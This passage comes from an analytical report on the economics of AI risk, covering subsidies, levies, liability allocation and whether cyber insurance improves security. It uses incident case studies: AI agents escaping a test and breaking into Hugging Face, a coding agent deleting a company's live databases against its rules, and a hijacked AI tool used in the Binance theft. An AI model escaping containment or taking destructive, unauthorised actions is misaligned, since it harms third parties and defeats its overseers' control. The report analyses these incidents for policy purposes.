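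A credit can cost less than the grant above if it rewards only extra spending. If the government pays 70% of whatever the firm spends above a baseline of 11.0, each further dollar of care still costs the firm 30 cents, so the firm still spends 23.0, but the public pays only 8.4. The US research tax credit also has a baseline. Baselines are difficult to set well because a firm that expects the credit can cut its spending first to get a lower one. If the baseline follows recent spending, an extra dollar this year also reduces next year's credit.

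There is little direct evidence on subsidies for AI security, but economists have studied tax credits for research and development for decades. In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen compared nine rich countries and found that a 10% cut in the cost of research raised spending on it by about 1% at first and by nearly 10% in the long run. If that long-run relationship held for a 70% cut, spending would more than triple. The firm in the example only about doubles its spending, so the example does not assume an unusually strong response. The slow start is more worrying, because a model may be obsolete before most of the extra research happens.

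*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, is stronger evidence because it compares similar British companies just above and just below the size limit for more generous tax relief. Those below the limit did more research and produced more patents, and companies working on related technologies also benefited. The researchers think the effect was large partly because smaller firms struggle to raise money, which may be less of a problem for a leading AI developer.

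Companies may also relabel other spending as research. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that relabelling accounted for about 24% of the research spending that companies reported under a Chinese tax scheme. Developers could easily do the same with AI safety. Much safety work also makes a product easier to sell, so a developer could claim a credit for work it would have done anyway. A narrow credit, such as one for secure hardware that stores model weights, would be easier for tax inspectors to check.

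These studies measure spending and patents, so they leave open how many accidents or thefts a security subsidy would prevent.

### Public research and testing

A government can also do or commission the work itself and publish the results. In 2023, Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both budgets may have changed since. The British budget, the larger of the two, was less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024.

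Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a small institute can still be useful. In August 2026, according to CSIS, the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. A developer might have kept such a result to itself, but customers, insurers and rival developers can all learn from a published one. A tax-funded institute also has less reason to please developers than an auditor they pay, although it may need their cooperation to test models before release.

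Governments could also fund another public good, information about accidents. CSIS proposes an anonymous database of AI incidents at the US standards agency, NIST, modelled on one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS considers the AI database the cheapest of its four recommendations.

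A shortage of experts may limit how much security any subsidy can buy. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have contributed significantly to a group of neglected problems that includes protecting model weights and containing rogue AI, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. The scarcest include experienced security engineers from AI labs, cloud companies and national security agencies. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that a significant part of the increase in US government research spending went into higher salaries, because the number of scientists could not grow quickly. A sudden subsidy for AI security could also go partly into higher salaries, so it would make sense to spend some of the money on training.

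### Premium subsidies

China is using public money to make insurance cheaper for technology companies. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 measures to expand "sci-tech insurance", with AI among the priority sectors. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) describes the measures as part of a push for technological self-reliance. China Daily's *每日一词* (2026) lists failed research projects, the cost of bringing research to market and stolen intellectual property among the risks covered, so much of this insurance protects companies against their own losses rather than protecting other people from harm.

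Some local governments in China subsidise technology insurance premiums. According to Shanghai Securities News' *从“不敢保”到“抱团保” 科技保险机制稳步健全* (2026), Chengdu pays 70% of the premium for priority types of cover, and Beijing's Haidian district pays the whole premium for small technology firms in key fields. Shenzhen subsidises 21 types of insurance, up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). None of these schemes is only for AI. Chinese insurers also set up a joint pool for the AI industry in May, so that no company has to bear an extreme loss alone.

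People's Daily's *9.9万亿元让创新有保险（经济新方位）* (2026) reports that this insurance provided 9.9 trillion yuan of cover in the first nine months of 2026. This is the amount insured, so it is weak evidence of how much governments paid or whether anyone became safer. The figures are also hard to compare. China Life's property insurance company alone reported 13.7 trillion yuan of cover by mid-year, probably because it included all its cover for technology companies, while the national figure includes only cover for technological activities.

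A premium subsidy without conditions can make a firm more dangerous. In the worked example, a firm that owns only 300 would rather stay uninsured, at a cost of 21.0, than pay a flat premium of 100. If the government pays the whole premium, the firm accepts the insurance and stops spending on care. Victims then receive full compensation, but the expected loss triples from 33.3 to 100, and taxpayers pay for all of it.

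The result is very different if the government pays the premium only for firms that spend 20.0 on care, and the insurer can verify this spending. The firm accepts because 20.0 is slightly less than the 21.0 it would bear uninsured. The expected loss falls to 13.5, which is also the premium the government pays. Requiring the ideal 23.0 would fail because the firm would rather stay uninsured.

American farming provides some evidence that subsidised insurance can weaken precautions. Between 1989 and 2013, the US government raised its subsidy for crop insurance premiums from about 20% to 60%, and many more farmers bought cover. Francis Annan and Wolfram Schlenker found in *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat* (2015) that extreme heat reduced the yield of insured maize 67% more than that of uninsured maize. They attribute this to insured farmers having less reason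 to adapt. Farmers on riskier land may also buy more insurance, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from moral hazard.

The Shenzhen government's draft plan, *深圳市关于保险业助力科技创新和产业发展的行动方案（2026-2028年）*, encourages insurers to offer AI companies risk assessments and security tests. It also encourages the city's districts to subsidise premiums, but companies would not have to pass a test to get the subsidy. Adding that condition would give them a much better reason to fix what the tests find.

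### The letter of August 2026

AI developers have asked for public money. In the open letter of 27 August 2026, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they and the other signatories asked governments to "fund cyber defense", giving priority to essential services that lack the money or staff to protect themselves. They also asked governments to help hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get defensive AI tools and people who can install them. They said leading AI companies should provide "significant funding", training and access to their models.

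Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*, cites a warning from US agencies that attackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers, and that water utilities were among the sectors at risk. The security firm CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026, attackers picked up 88% of newly published attack methods within 48 hours. A small water utility is unlikely to keep up with that pace on its own budget, and it did nothing to create the problem.

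But the signatories include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and other companies that sell security products, so some of the public money they are asking for could go to them. The request may still be right, but governments should compare prices and check that the tools work.

Governments also have to choose between protecting infrastructure and protecting AI systems. Chaver thinks securing critical infrastructure already gets relatively plentiful money and attention, and would have more people work on guarding model weights and controlling rogue AI. The signatories say security teams for critical infrastructure have long had too few resources. Both could be right, because research on protecting water systems can be well funded while the local water company cannot afford to replace its old computers.

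After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, CSIS reports, but OpenAI has not agreed.

### Taxpayers or a levy

The obvious objection to subsidies is that taxpayers would pay for security at some of the world's most valuable companies. In the worked example, the 70% matching grant reduces society's total cost by 11.3, from 44.3 to 33.0, but nearly all of that gain goes to the firm, whose own costs fall by 11.1. Outsiders' expected loss falls by 16.3, barely more than the 16.1 that taxpayers spend. Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If this adds 20% to the cost of every dollar raised, the public ends up about 3.0 worse off, although society as a whole still gains.

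A levy on developers could fund the matching grant. Suppose the firm has to pay a levy of 16.1 regardless of how much it spends on care. Another dollar of care still costs the firm 30 cents, so it still spends 23.0. Its total cost is 26.0, the same as if it had paid for all 23.0 itself. Taxpayers pay nothing, and outsiders keep the whole benefit of 16.3.

| Policy | Spending on care | Expected loss | Cost to taxpayers | Firm's total cost |
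|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 11.0 | 33.3 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Lump sum of 16.1 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 6.0 |
| 70% matching grant | 23.0 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 9.9 |
| 70% credit above 11.0 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 17.6 |
| 70% matching grant and levy | 23.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 26.0 |
| Free insurance, no conditions | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Free insurance if care is 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 20.0 |

The firm likes free insurance without conditions best and the levy least, which is roughly the reverse of how these options rank for everyone else. Companies' support for a subsidy is therefore poor evidence that the subsidy is well designed.

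Industries already pay for some public safety work through fees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. An AI levy could rise with a developer's revenue or the computing power it uses, so that a start-up would owe less than Google. The levy would discourage growth a little and would not reward careful developers, so it would need to fund something that rewards them, such as matching grants.

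A levy could also depend on risk. Trout suggests that the government could insure AI disasters too large for private insurers, charge premiums that reflect each developer's risk, and spend the money on safety. In the example, a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others, would equal the 70% of the expected loss that falls on outsiders. The firm would then spend 23.0 on care without any grant, and the government would collect 7.0. But officials would have to measure the firm's risk, which insurers already find difficult.

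Developers would probably pass part of any levy on to their customers. That is easier to justify than charging taxpayers who do not use AI, but some developers would escape the levy. A company that releases a free model from abroad may have no local revenue to tax, and hackers can still use its model against a local hospital. The cost of defending the hospital would then fall on other developers or come out of general taxes.

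## Who could have prevented the harm: what incidents show

Developers and customers can each argue that the other could have prevented an AI accident more cheaply. Four kinds of incident give some idea of who is right. Companies rarely publish what prevention would have cost, so any cost figure below without a source is a guess or an invented example.

### An agent that deleted its owner's data

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. No attacker was involved, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026). The agent used an access token (a kind of password for software) that had too many permissions. The backups were also deleted, and the newest remaining copy was three months old.

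PocketOS could probably have prevented this cheaply. An engineer can narrow a token's permissions in an hour or two, and a small company can keep a separate backup for perhaps a few hundred dollars a month. The model's developer would have had a harder job. It could train the model to ask before deleting anything, but programmers delete test databases all the time and would soon tire of approving each deletion. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that the size of a loss depends on both what an agent did and where it did it, so insurers should set prices by customer and task instead of by product.

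This doesn't clear the developer completely, because the agent broke safety rules. The agent also wrote a confession, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what went wrong.

Sometimes the vendor can fix the problem more cheaply. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, which also hosts its customers' applications, deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones. It could make this change once for all its customers because it ran the databases as well as the agent.

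A company in PocketOS's position can usually recover little. If it paid $200 a month for the agent and the deletion cost it $100,000, a liability cap of 12 months' fees would limit its recovery to $2,400. Its insurer might pay nothing, because cyber policies usually assume an intruder and this agent had valid credentials. Even a policy that explicitly covers AI may have a low limit for AI claims, as in Salangsang's example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for one. Most of the loss therefore stays with the customer, which seems about right if the customer could have prevented it with an afternoon's work.

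### Agents that escaped from tests

No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), the agents escaped from their test between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reportedly learned of this only when Hugging Face wrote on 16 July about an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

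Hugging Face limited the damage by catching the intrusion, but it would have struggled to prevent it because the agents used a flaw that nobody knew to repair. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the flaw was previously unknown and that the agents also used stolen credentials.

OpenAI was in a much better position to stop the attack. It ran the test without its usual restrictions on dangerous hacking, which was reasonable because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. But OpenAI could have monitored for activity outside the test and cut the connection without spoiling the result. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had already paid to develop them, so using them in the test might have cost little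 more than computing power and some engineers' time. However, it is harder to catch a new attack than to say afterwards that a system would have caught it.

Hugging Face did its own investigation and clean-up. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent". He requested computing power for shared defences and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others could study them.

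In November, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks (Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). The state relies on consumer protection law and public nuisance, a doctrine about dangers to the community, so it can avoid some of the obstacles a hacked company would face in a negligence case. It wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of these counted as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000, but a court could also count every misled user as a violation, which would make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits. OpenAI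 replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

Other victims may not know whom to sue. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes apparently failed attempts by AI agents to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The research lab Transluce reported them to the Canadian government only in late September. It said the agents behaved like others it had traced to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. Anthropic also took months to tell the governments affected by its own agents. A rule that makes the developer pay therefore needs a duty to disclose incidents promptly, or the developer may never be asked to pay.

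### A criminal who rents a model

The hacker who spent about $5,000 on AI credits and broke into more than 100 websites is a harder case. At the invented cost of $100,000 per victim used earlier, the damage would be more than $10 million. The hacker caused it, but criminals are hard to find and often can't pay.

The websites' owners could have kept their software up to date. If this costs $500 a site, protecting the 100 victims would have cost $50,000, but nobody knew in advance which sites the hacker would choose. If 100,000 sites were equally vulnerable, protecting all of them would have cost $50 million, five times the damage from this one spree. With 20 such sprees a year, the damage would be $200 million and the updates would clearly be worth buying.

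A developer could watch for accounts that attack one website after another. Suppose it spends $5 million a year on this and stops 10 of the 20 sprees. If eight of those 10 hackers then switch to another company's model, the monitoring prevents only two sprees, but that still prevents $20 million of damage. The developer would have no financial reason to spend the money, because the 20 hackers bring in only $100,000 of revenue, at $5,000 each, and strangers bear the damage.

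Monitoring also has limits. ITPro reports that criminals resell access to AI models on underground forums, so the person using an account may not be the one who opened it. Very strict monitoring would block some security staff testing their own websites.

For now, the victims pay for the clean-up. Developers should probably pay to monitor their accounts, website owners to install updates, and governments to repair free software that thousands of sites share.

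### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

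The AI tool was Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this was the only new part of the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. An earlier case offers some support for this. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and that theft did not depend on a hijacked AI tool.

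But an attack can use mostly old methods and still depend on one new step. Suppose the hackers had a 60% chance of success with the tool and a 20% chance without it. The tool would then account for two thirds of the expected loss, or $4.2 billion of the $6.3 billion. If the hackers would have succeeded anyway, better AI security would have saved nothing, and Binance should have spent the money on checking job interviews and controlling transfers. We can't tell from Segal's argument which case is closer to the truth, because it is about how new the methods were.

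On either view, Binance could probably have prevented the theft most cheaply. It could limit what its AI tool had access to and require several people to approve large transfers. If extra checks cost $20 million a year, including business lost to delays, they would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of such a theft by about a third of a percentage point. If Binance built the tool on another company's model, that company might have made it harder to hijack, but would not have decided how much access the tool got.

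The FBI said in November that the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency. Binance will lose the remaining $5.1 billion or so if it repays its customers; otherwise, they will. The customers could have prevented their losses only by keeping their money somewhere else.

### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits count

Four cases can't show how common each kind of harm is. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, covers 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and 249 generative AI lawsuits in the Database of AI Litigation. It also covers insurers' regulatory filings and state laws.

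The incidents and the lawsuits are mostly about different things. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 599 of the 713 incidents, or 84%, involve misinformation and deepfakes. The other 114 cover everything else, including deleted databases and break-ins. Among the lawsuits, 150 of 249, or 60%, accuse developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly. These cases are about how companies built their models, so they reveal little about who should pay when a model causes an accident. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) notes that deployers, the customers who put these models to use, "barely register in the data yet".

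Romanosky and Robinson sort the causes into six groups: model error, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud and deception, and bad governance by managers. This grouping helps an insurer decide which policy a loss falls under. It is less useful for deciding who should pay, because a "security vulnerability" could be the fault of the developer, the customer or an ordinary software company.

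Lawsuits are a poor measure of harm because people sue only when they can find a defendant with money, have a claim that the law recognises, and expect to win more than they spend on lawyers. Copyright owners often meet all three conditions. US courts can award them up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of any loss. But someone who appears in a deepfake may never find out who made it.

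*Visible to the Court* (2026) finds a similar mismatch between US federal court opinions and recorded incidents. Intellectual property accounts for about 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category accounts for only 0.2% of incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that would include many accidents, make up 26% of incidents but have no clear counterpart in the opinions.

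Incident records are biased toward harms that are public by nature, such as a fake video of a politician, because a company that loses its own data can keep quiet. The PocketOS incident is known because the company's founder made it public. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. That looks low given that, according to California, OpenAI alone admitted to more than 80. RAND also cautions that the incidents have not been fully confirmed.

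Incident counts also don't measure how large each incident was. If the 599 cases of misinformation and deepfakes had cost $100,000 each, the total would have been about $60 million, or 1% of the Binance theft.

Insurance claims should be better evidence because they include amounts, but AI losses may be hard to identify in them. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data, although businesses rank it as their second biggest risk. The insurer Allianz thinks this is because most AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and many insurers don't yet track AI's part in them. Some of the gap may also come from businesses worrying about losses that have not happened yet.

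*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that company spending on frontier AI models has grown 25-fold since 2023, while lawsuits over them have grown only about threefold, so there are 88% fewer lawsuits per dollar spent. This doesn't show that AI has become 88% safer, because lawsuits take time to arrive and liability caps make some of them pointless. Lawsuits may also be focusing more on how systems act after deployment, according to an analysis by the consulting firm J.S. Held (Carolino, 2026). If that continues, customers will probably appear in court more often.

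### When both parties need to take care

At PocketOS, either a token with narrower permissions or a model that followed instructions more reliably would probably have saved the data. In such cases, the loss can fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Assigning the loss is harder when the developer and the customer each guard against a different route of attack.

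Suppose criminals could take over a company's AI agent, causing a loss of 1,000 (all amounts are in millions of dollars). Without precautions, the yearly chance is 10%. Half of this risk comes from tricking the model, which only the developer can make harder, and half from stealing employees' passwords, which only the customer can guard. If the developer spends x and the customer spends y, the expected loss is

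50·e^(−x/10) + 50·e^(−y/10)

The developer's and the customer's best spending levels each satisfy 1 − 5·e^(−x/10) = 0, so x = 10·ln 5 ≈ 16.1 for each. If both spend this much, the expected loss is 20.0 and the total cost is 52.2.

A simple rule works when investigators can tell how the criminals got in. The developer pays if the criminals tricked the model, and the customer pays if they stole a password, so both spend 16.1.

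If the evidence is missing, a court might split the loss in half. Each party then pays the full cost of its own care but gets only half of the benefit. The developer minimises x + 25·e^(−x/10), plus a share of the other risk, which it can't control, so it spends 10·ln 2.5 ≈ 9.2. The customer does the same, and the expected loss doubles to 40.0.

Changing the shares does not help, because a larger share for one party means a smaller share for the other. Bengt Holmström proved more generally in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a group cannot give every member the full reward for extra effort if it only divides up its joint result.

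A negligence rule avoids this problem. Suppose the developer must pay the whole loss if it spent less than 16.1 on care, and the customer bears it otherwise. The developer will spend 16.1, because spending less would cost it at least 36.1, even if the customer is careful. The customer then expects to bear any loss in full, so it also spends 16.1. John Prather Brown developed the theory behind this in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973).

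The rule also works the other way round, with the developer paying unless the customer was careless:

| Who bears the loss | Developer spends | Customer spends | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, always | 16.1 | 0 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Customer, always | 0 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Half each | 9.2 | 9.2 | 40.0 | 58.3 |
| Customer, unless the developer was careless | 16.1 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 52.2 |
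| Developer, unless the customer was careless | 16.1 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 52.2 |

The last two rules lead to the same care, but the second is usually easier for a court to apply. The court has to decide whether the customer should have protected its passwords or restricted the agent's permissions, rather than how well the developer should have trained its model. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* notes that deployers can already be liable for failing to take reasonable care, so judging customers this way would not be new.

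Many legal scholars go further and would make companies that distribute AI pay regardless of fault, because it is so hard to prove that an opaque system was defective or that its maker was careless. Mark Geistfeld disagrees with their reasoning, writing in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog that mainstream theory "decisively biases the analysis" towards strict liability. One reason for caution is that, in the table, the customer spends nothing if the developer always pays. A defence for cases where the customer was careless would fix that if courts set the standard at about the right level, but if they required the customer to spend only 5, it would spend only 5.

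### Why one rule does not fit all four cases

The "deployer" of an AI system may not be an ordinary business customer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses definitions from the EU's AI Act. The deployer is the party that used the system under its own authority when the harm occurred, while the provider put the system on the market or into service under its own name. A third party, the upstream provider, supplied the part that failed. By these definitions, OpenAI was the deployer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the hacker was in effect the deployer in the $5,000 spree.

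| Case | If the developer always pays | If the deployer always pays |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Customers have less reason to restrict their agents | PocketOS pays, and could have prevented the loss cheaply |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI pays | OpenAI pays |
| $5,000 spree | The developer has a reason to watch its accounts | The bill goes to a criminal |
| Binance | A developer may pay for access it did not grant | Binance pays, and has a reason to restrict its tool |

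Making the deployer pay works well in three of the four cases. It fails when the deployer is a criminal. In that case, the developer that rented out the model is the better choice, at least if it ignored signs of abuse. Ordinary customers would still need protection from flaws they could not see or guard against, such as a model's failure to follow clear instructions.

Better records could settle much of what is still disputed. For an accident like the one at PocketOS, investigators need to know what the agent had permission to do and which instructions it broke. For an escape from a test, they need to know which safeguards were off and how long the developer took to notice. For a hacking spree, they need to know whether the developer's systems flagged the account and whether other models refused the same requests. For Binance, the main question is whether the thieves could have reached the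 money without the AI tool. Each record should also include what the missing precaution would have cost and who finally paid for the harm, since incident databases seldom include either.

Much of this information is on the companies' own servers. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one.

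## Do insurance premiums make firms safer?

Companies hold much of the evidence about AI accidents on their own servers, and an insurer can ask to see it before agreeing to cover them. Cyber insurance, sold since the late 1990s, is the closest test of whether insurers use this power to make firms safer.

Whether insurance premiums make firms safer depends partly on r, the fraction of any reduction in expected loss that insurers pass on as a lower premium. In the worked example, insurance made the firm safer only if r was above 0.3. Insurers do not publish r, but their price lists and application forms give some idea of it.

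### How cyber insurers set premiums

American insurers file their policies and prices with state regulators. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected more than 180 of these filings from 2007 to 2017 for *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*. The filings contained 69 sets of coverage terms, 44 security questionnaires and 96 price schedules.

The simplest schedules charged every customer the same. One insurer assumed that a small business had a 0.20% chance each year of a computer attack costing $49,800. The expected loss was $99.60 a year, and the insurer charged $153 to cover that loss, its costs and a profit. A business with excellent security paid the same $153 as one with none, so r was zero.

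Other schedules started from the size of the company and adjusted for its industry, for example by multiplying the premium by 0.85 for accountants and 1.20 for healthcare. Some also took account of security. One Californian insurer multiplied the premium by as little as 0.80 if a company had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by as much as 1.20 if it did neither. On a $20,000 premium, that is a difference of up to $8,000. With four such factors, a company rated best on all of them would pay a fifth as much as one rated worst on all of them.

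This incentive is weaker than it looks because the insurer was rewarding a document. A company could get the whole discount by writing a policy and reviewing it every year, even if it never updated its servers. Insurers also admitted that they often guessed when setting rates. One told its regulator that it had set its rates "by analyzing the rates of the main competitors". Romanosky and colleagues take this to mean that the insurer was using someone else's guess.

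*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group with 12 insurance professionals in Britain. An insurer might meet a large client's head of security and read detailed reports. For small clients, it often relied on a short form, because there were many of them and they would go to a rival if they found the questions tiresome. The forms could also mislead. A company that tests its defences every month might have to answer "no" when asked if it tests them every quarter. Twelve people can't represent a whole market, but the commercial pressure they described is plausible.

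Insurers would find it even harder to justify checking the security of individuals. *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, by Jain, Hrle and Woods, examined 50 American and British home and cyber policies and found no evidence of discounts for people who used antivirus software or other protections. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year, too little to pay for much inspection.

### Do the required controls work?

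Insurers can also refuse to cover a firm that lacks certain protections. Trout reports that cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) and software that watches each computer for signs of attack. In a 2024 survey cited by the Geneva Association, 76% of companies said they had increased security spending to apply for cyber insurance. The association adds that insurers still struggle to tell how risky each company is. Insurers may therefore influence security more through the conditions they set than through the premiums they charge.

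More security spending does not always mean fewer break-ins. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that requiring a second proof of identity reduces the risk of account takeover by about 99%. The same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims and found a much smaller effect on whole companies. Even those that used multi-factor authentication very widely were only roughly 30% less likely to have an incident. Criminals who can't take over an account can try another route, and some companies may have overstated their protection.

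Hardening, which means switching off features and settings that attackers exploit, did better in Marsh McLennan's data. Companies that did it were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. They were probably careful in other ways too, so hardening may not explain the whole difference.

A company can also answer an insurer's questionnaire honestly and still be exposed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, give the example of a company that uses multi-factor authentication but forgets to turn it on for some old accounts. In 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes American medical bills, through a server without multi-factor authentication, although the parent company's policy required it.

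Insurers can save money by checking a company's answers about its security only after it makes a claim. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this as a game in which the company may lie to get a discount and the insurer must decide when an audit is worth its cost. Suppose a security measure costs $15,000 a year, and a company without it has a 10% yearly chance of making a $400,000 claim. If the insurer audits half of all claims and refuses to pay companies that lied, lying costs the company an average of $20,000 a year, so buying the measure is cheaper. If the insurer audits only a quarter of claims, lying costs an average of $10,000 a year, which is less than the price of the measure.

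In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company hit by ransomware. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but had used it only for its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Cases like this may deter companies from lying, but they do little to correct a manager who honestly but wrongly believes that every account is protected.

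### Fewer claims or less harm?

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

Cyber insurance became profitable again. American insurers paid out roughly 70 cents in claims for every dollar of cyber premiums in 2020, but only about 45 cents in 2022. The drop doesn't show that their customers became safer, because doubling premiums halves the payout per dollar even if claims stay the same.

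Total claims can also fall without firms becoming any safer. Suppose 100 companies each lose $1 million, and the insurer raises the deductible from $50,000 to $250,000. Claims fall from $95 million to $75 million, but the companies' losses still total $100 million.

Ransom payments are a more direct measure of harm, though an incomplete one. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2024 that payments had fallen from $983 million in 2021 to $567 million in 2022, then risen to a record of more than $1.1 billion in 2023. Insurers were doing well when payments reached that record. These figures include uninsured victims worldwide, so insured companies may still have become safer than they would otherwise have been.

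Insurance may also encourage some attacks. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransoms paid by insurers help hackers fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks. Suppose a victim could restore its systems for $3 million or pay a ransom of $1 million. Its insurer would save $2 million by paying, even if the ransom funds attacks that cost other people $5 million.

Tom Meurs and colleagues studied several hundred Dutch ransomware attacks in *Ransomware Economics* (2023). Insured victims were no more likely to pay the ransom than uninsured ones, but when they paid, they paid about 2.8 times as much. Other differences between insured and uninsured companies may explain some of this gap. Victims with backups they could restore were far less likely to pay, so an insurer that requires good backups could reduce both its own costs and the criminals' income.

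Insurers can also reduce claims by hiding evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff write that the lawyers insurers supply after a break-in sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might use the record in court. This protects the policyholder from lawsuits but prevents insurers from learning which safeguards work. Trout agrees that this happens and thinks disclosure laws are the remedy.

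### The sceptics

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to grow the cyber insurance market. It hoped insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff think this largely failed. Companies hid incidents, attackers changed their methods, and questionnaires missed important details, so most insurers priced by revenue and industry.

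They expect the same of AI insurance, because AI systems are at least as hard to assess and there is less agreement on how to secure them. But they accept that insurers may be able to price crashes by self-driving cars, because these crashes are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests in advance, though they concede that regulators will have many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require.

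Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue more broadly in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of what looks like regulation by insurers only repairs incentives that insurance itself weakened.

In the worked example, an insurer whose inspections achieve an r of 0.2 could truthfully say that they raised the insured firm's spending on care from nothing to 6.9 million. But the firm would have spent 11.0 million without the policy. To show that insurance reduces harm, a study has to compare insured firms with similar uninsured ones.

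Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly form, so the old price schedules are a poor guide to what insurers can do today. But a scan that finds an exposed server may not show what an AI agent inside the company has permission to do.

### Fire, cars and factories

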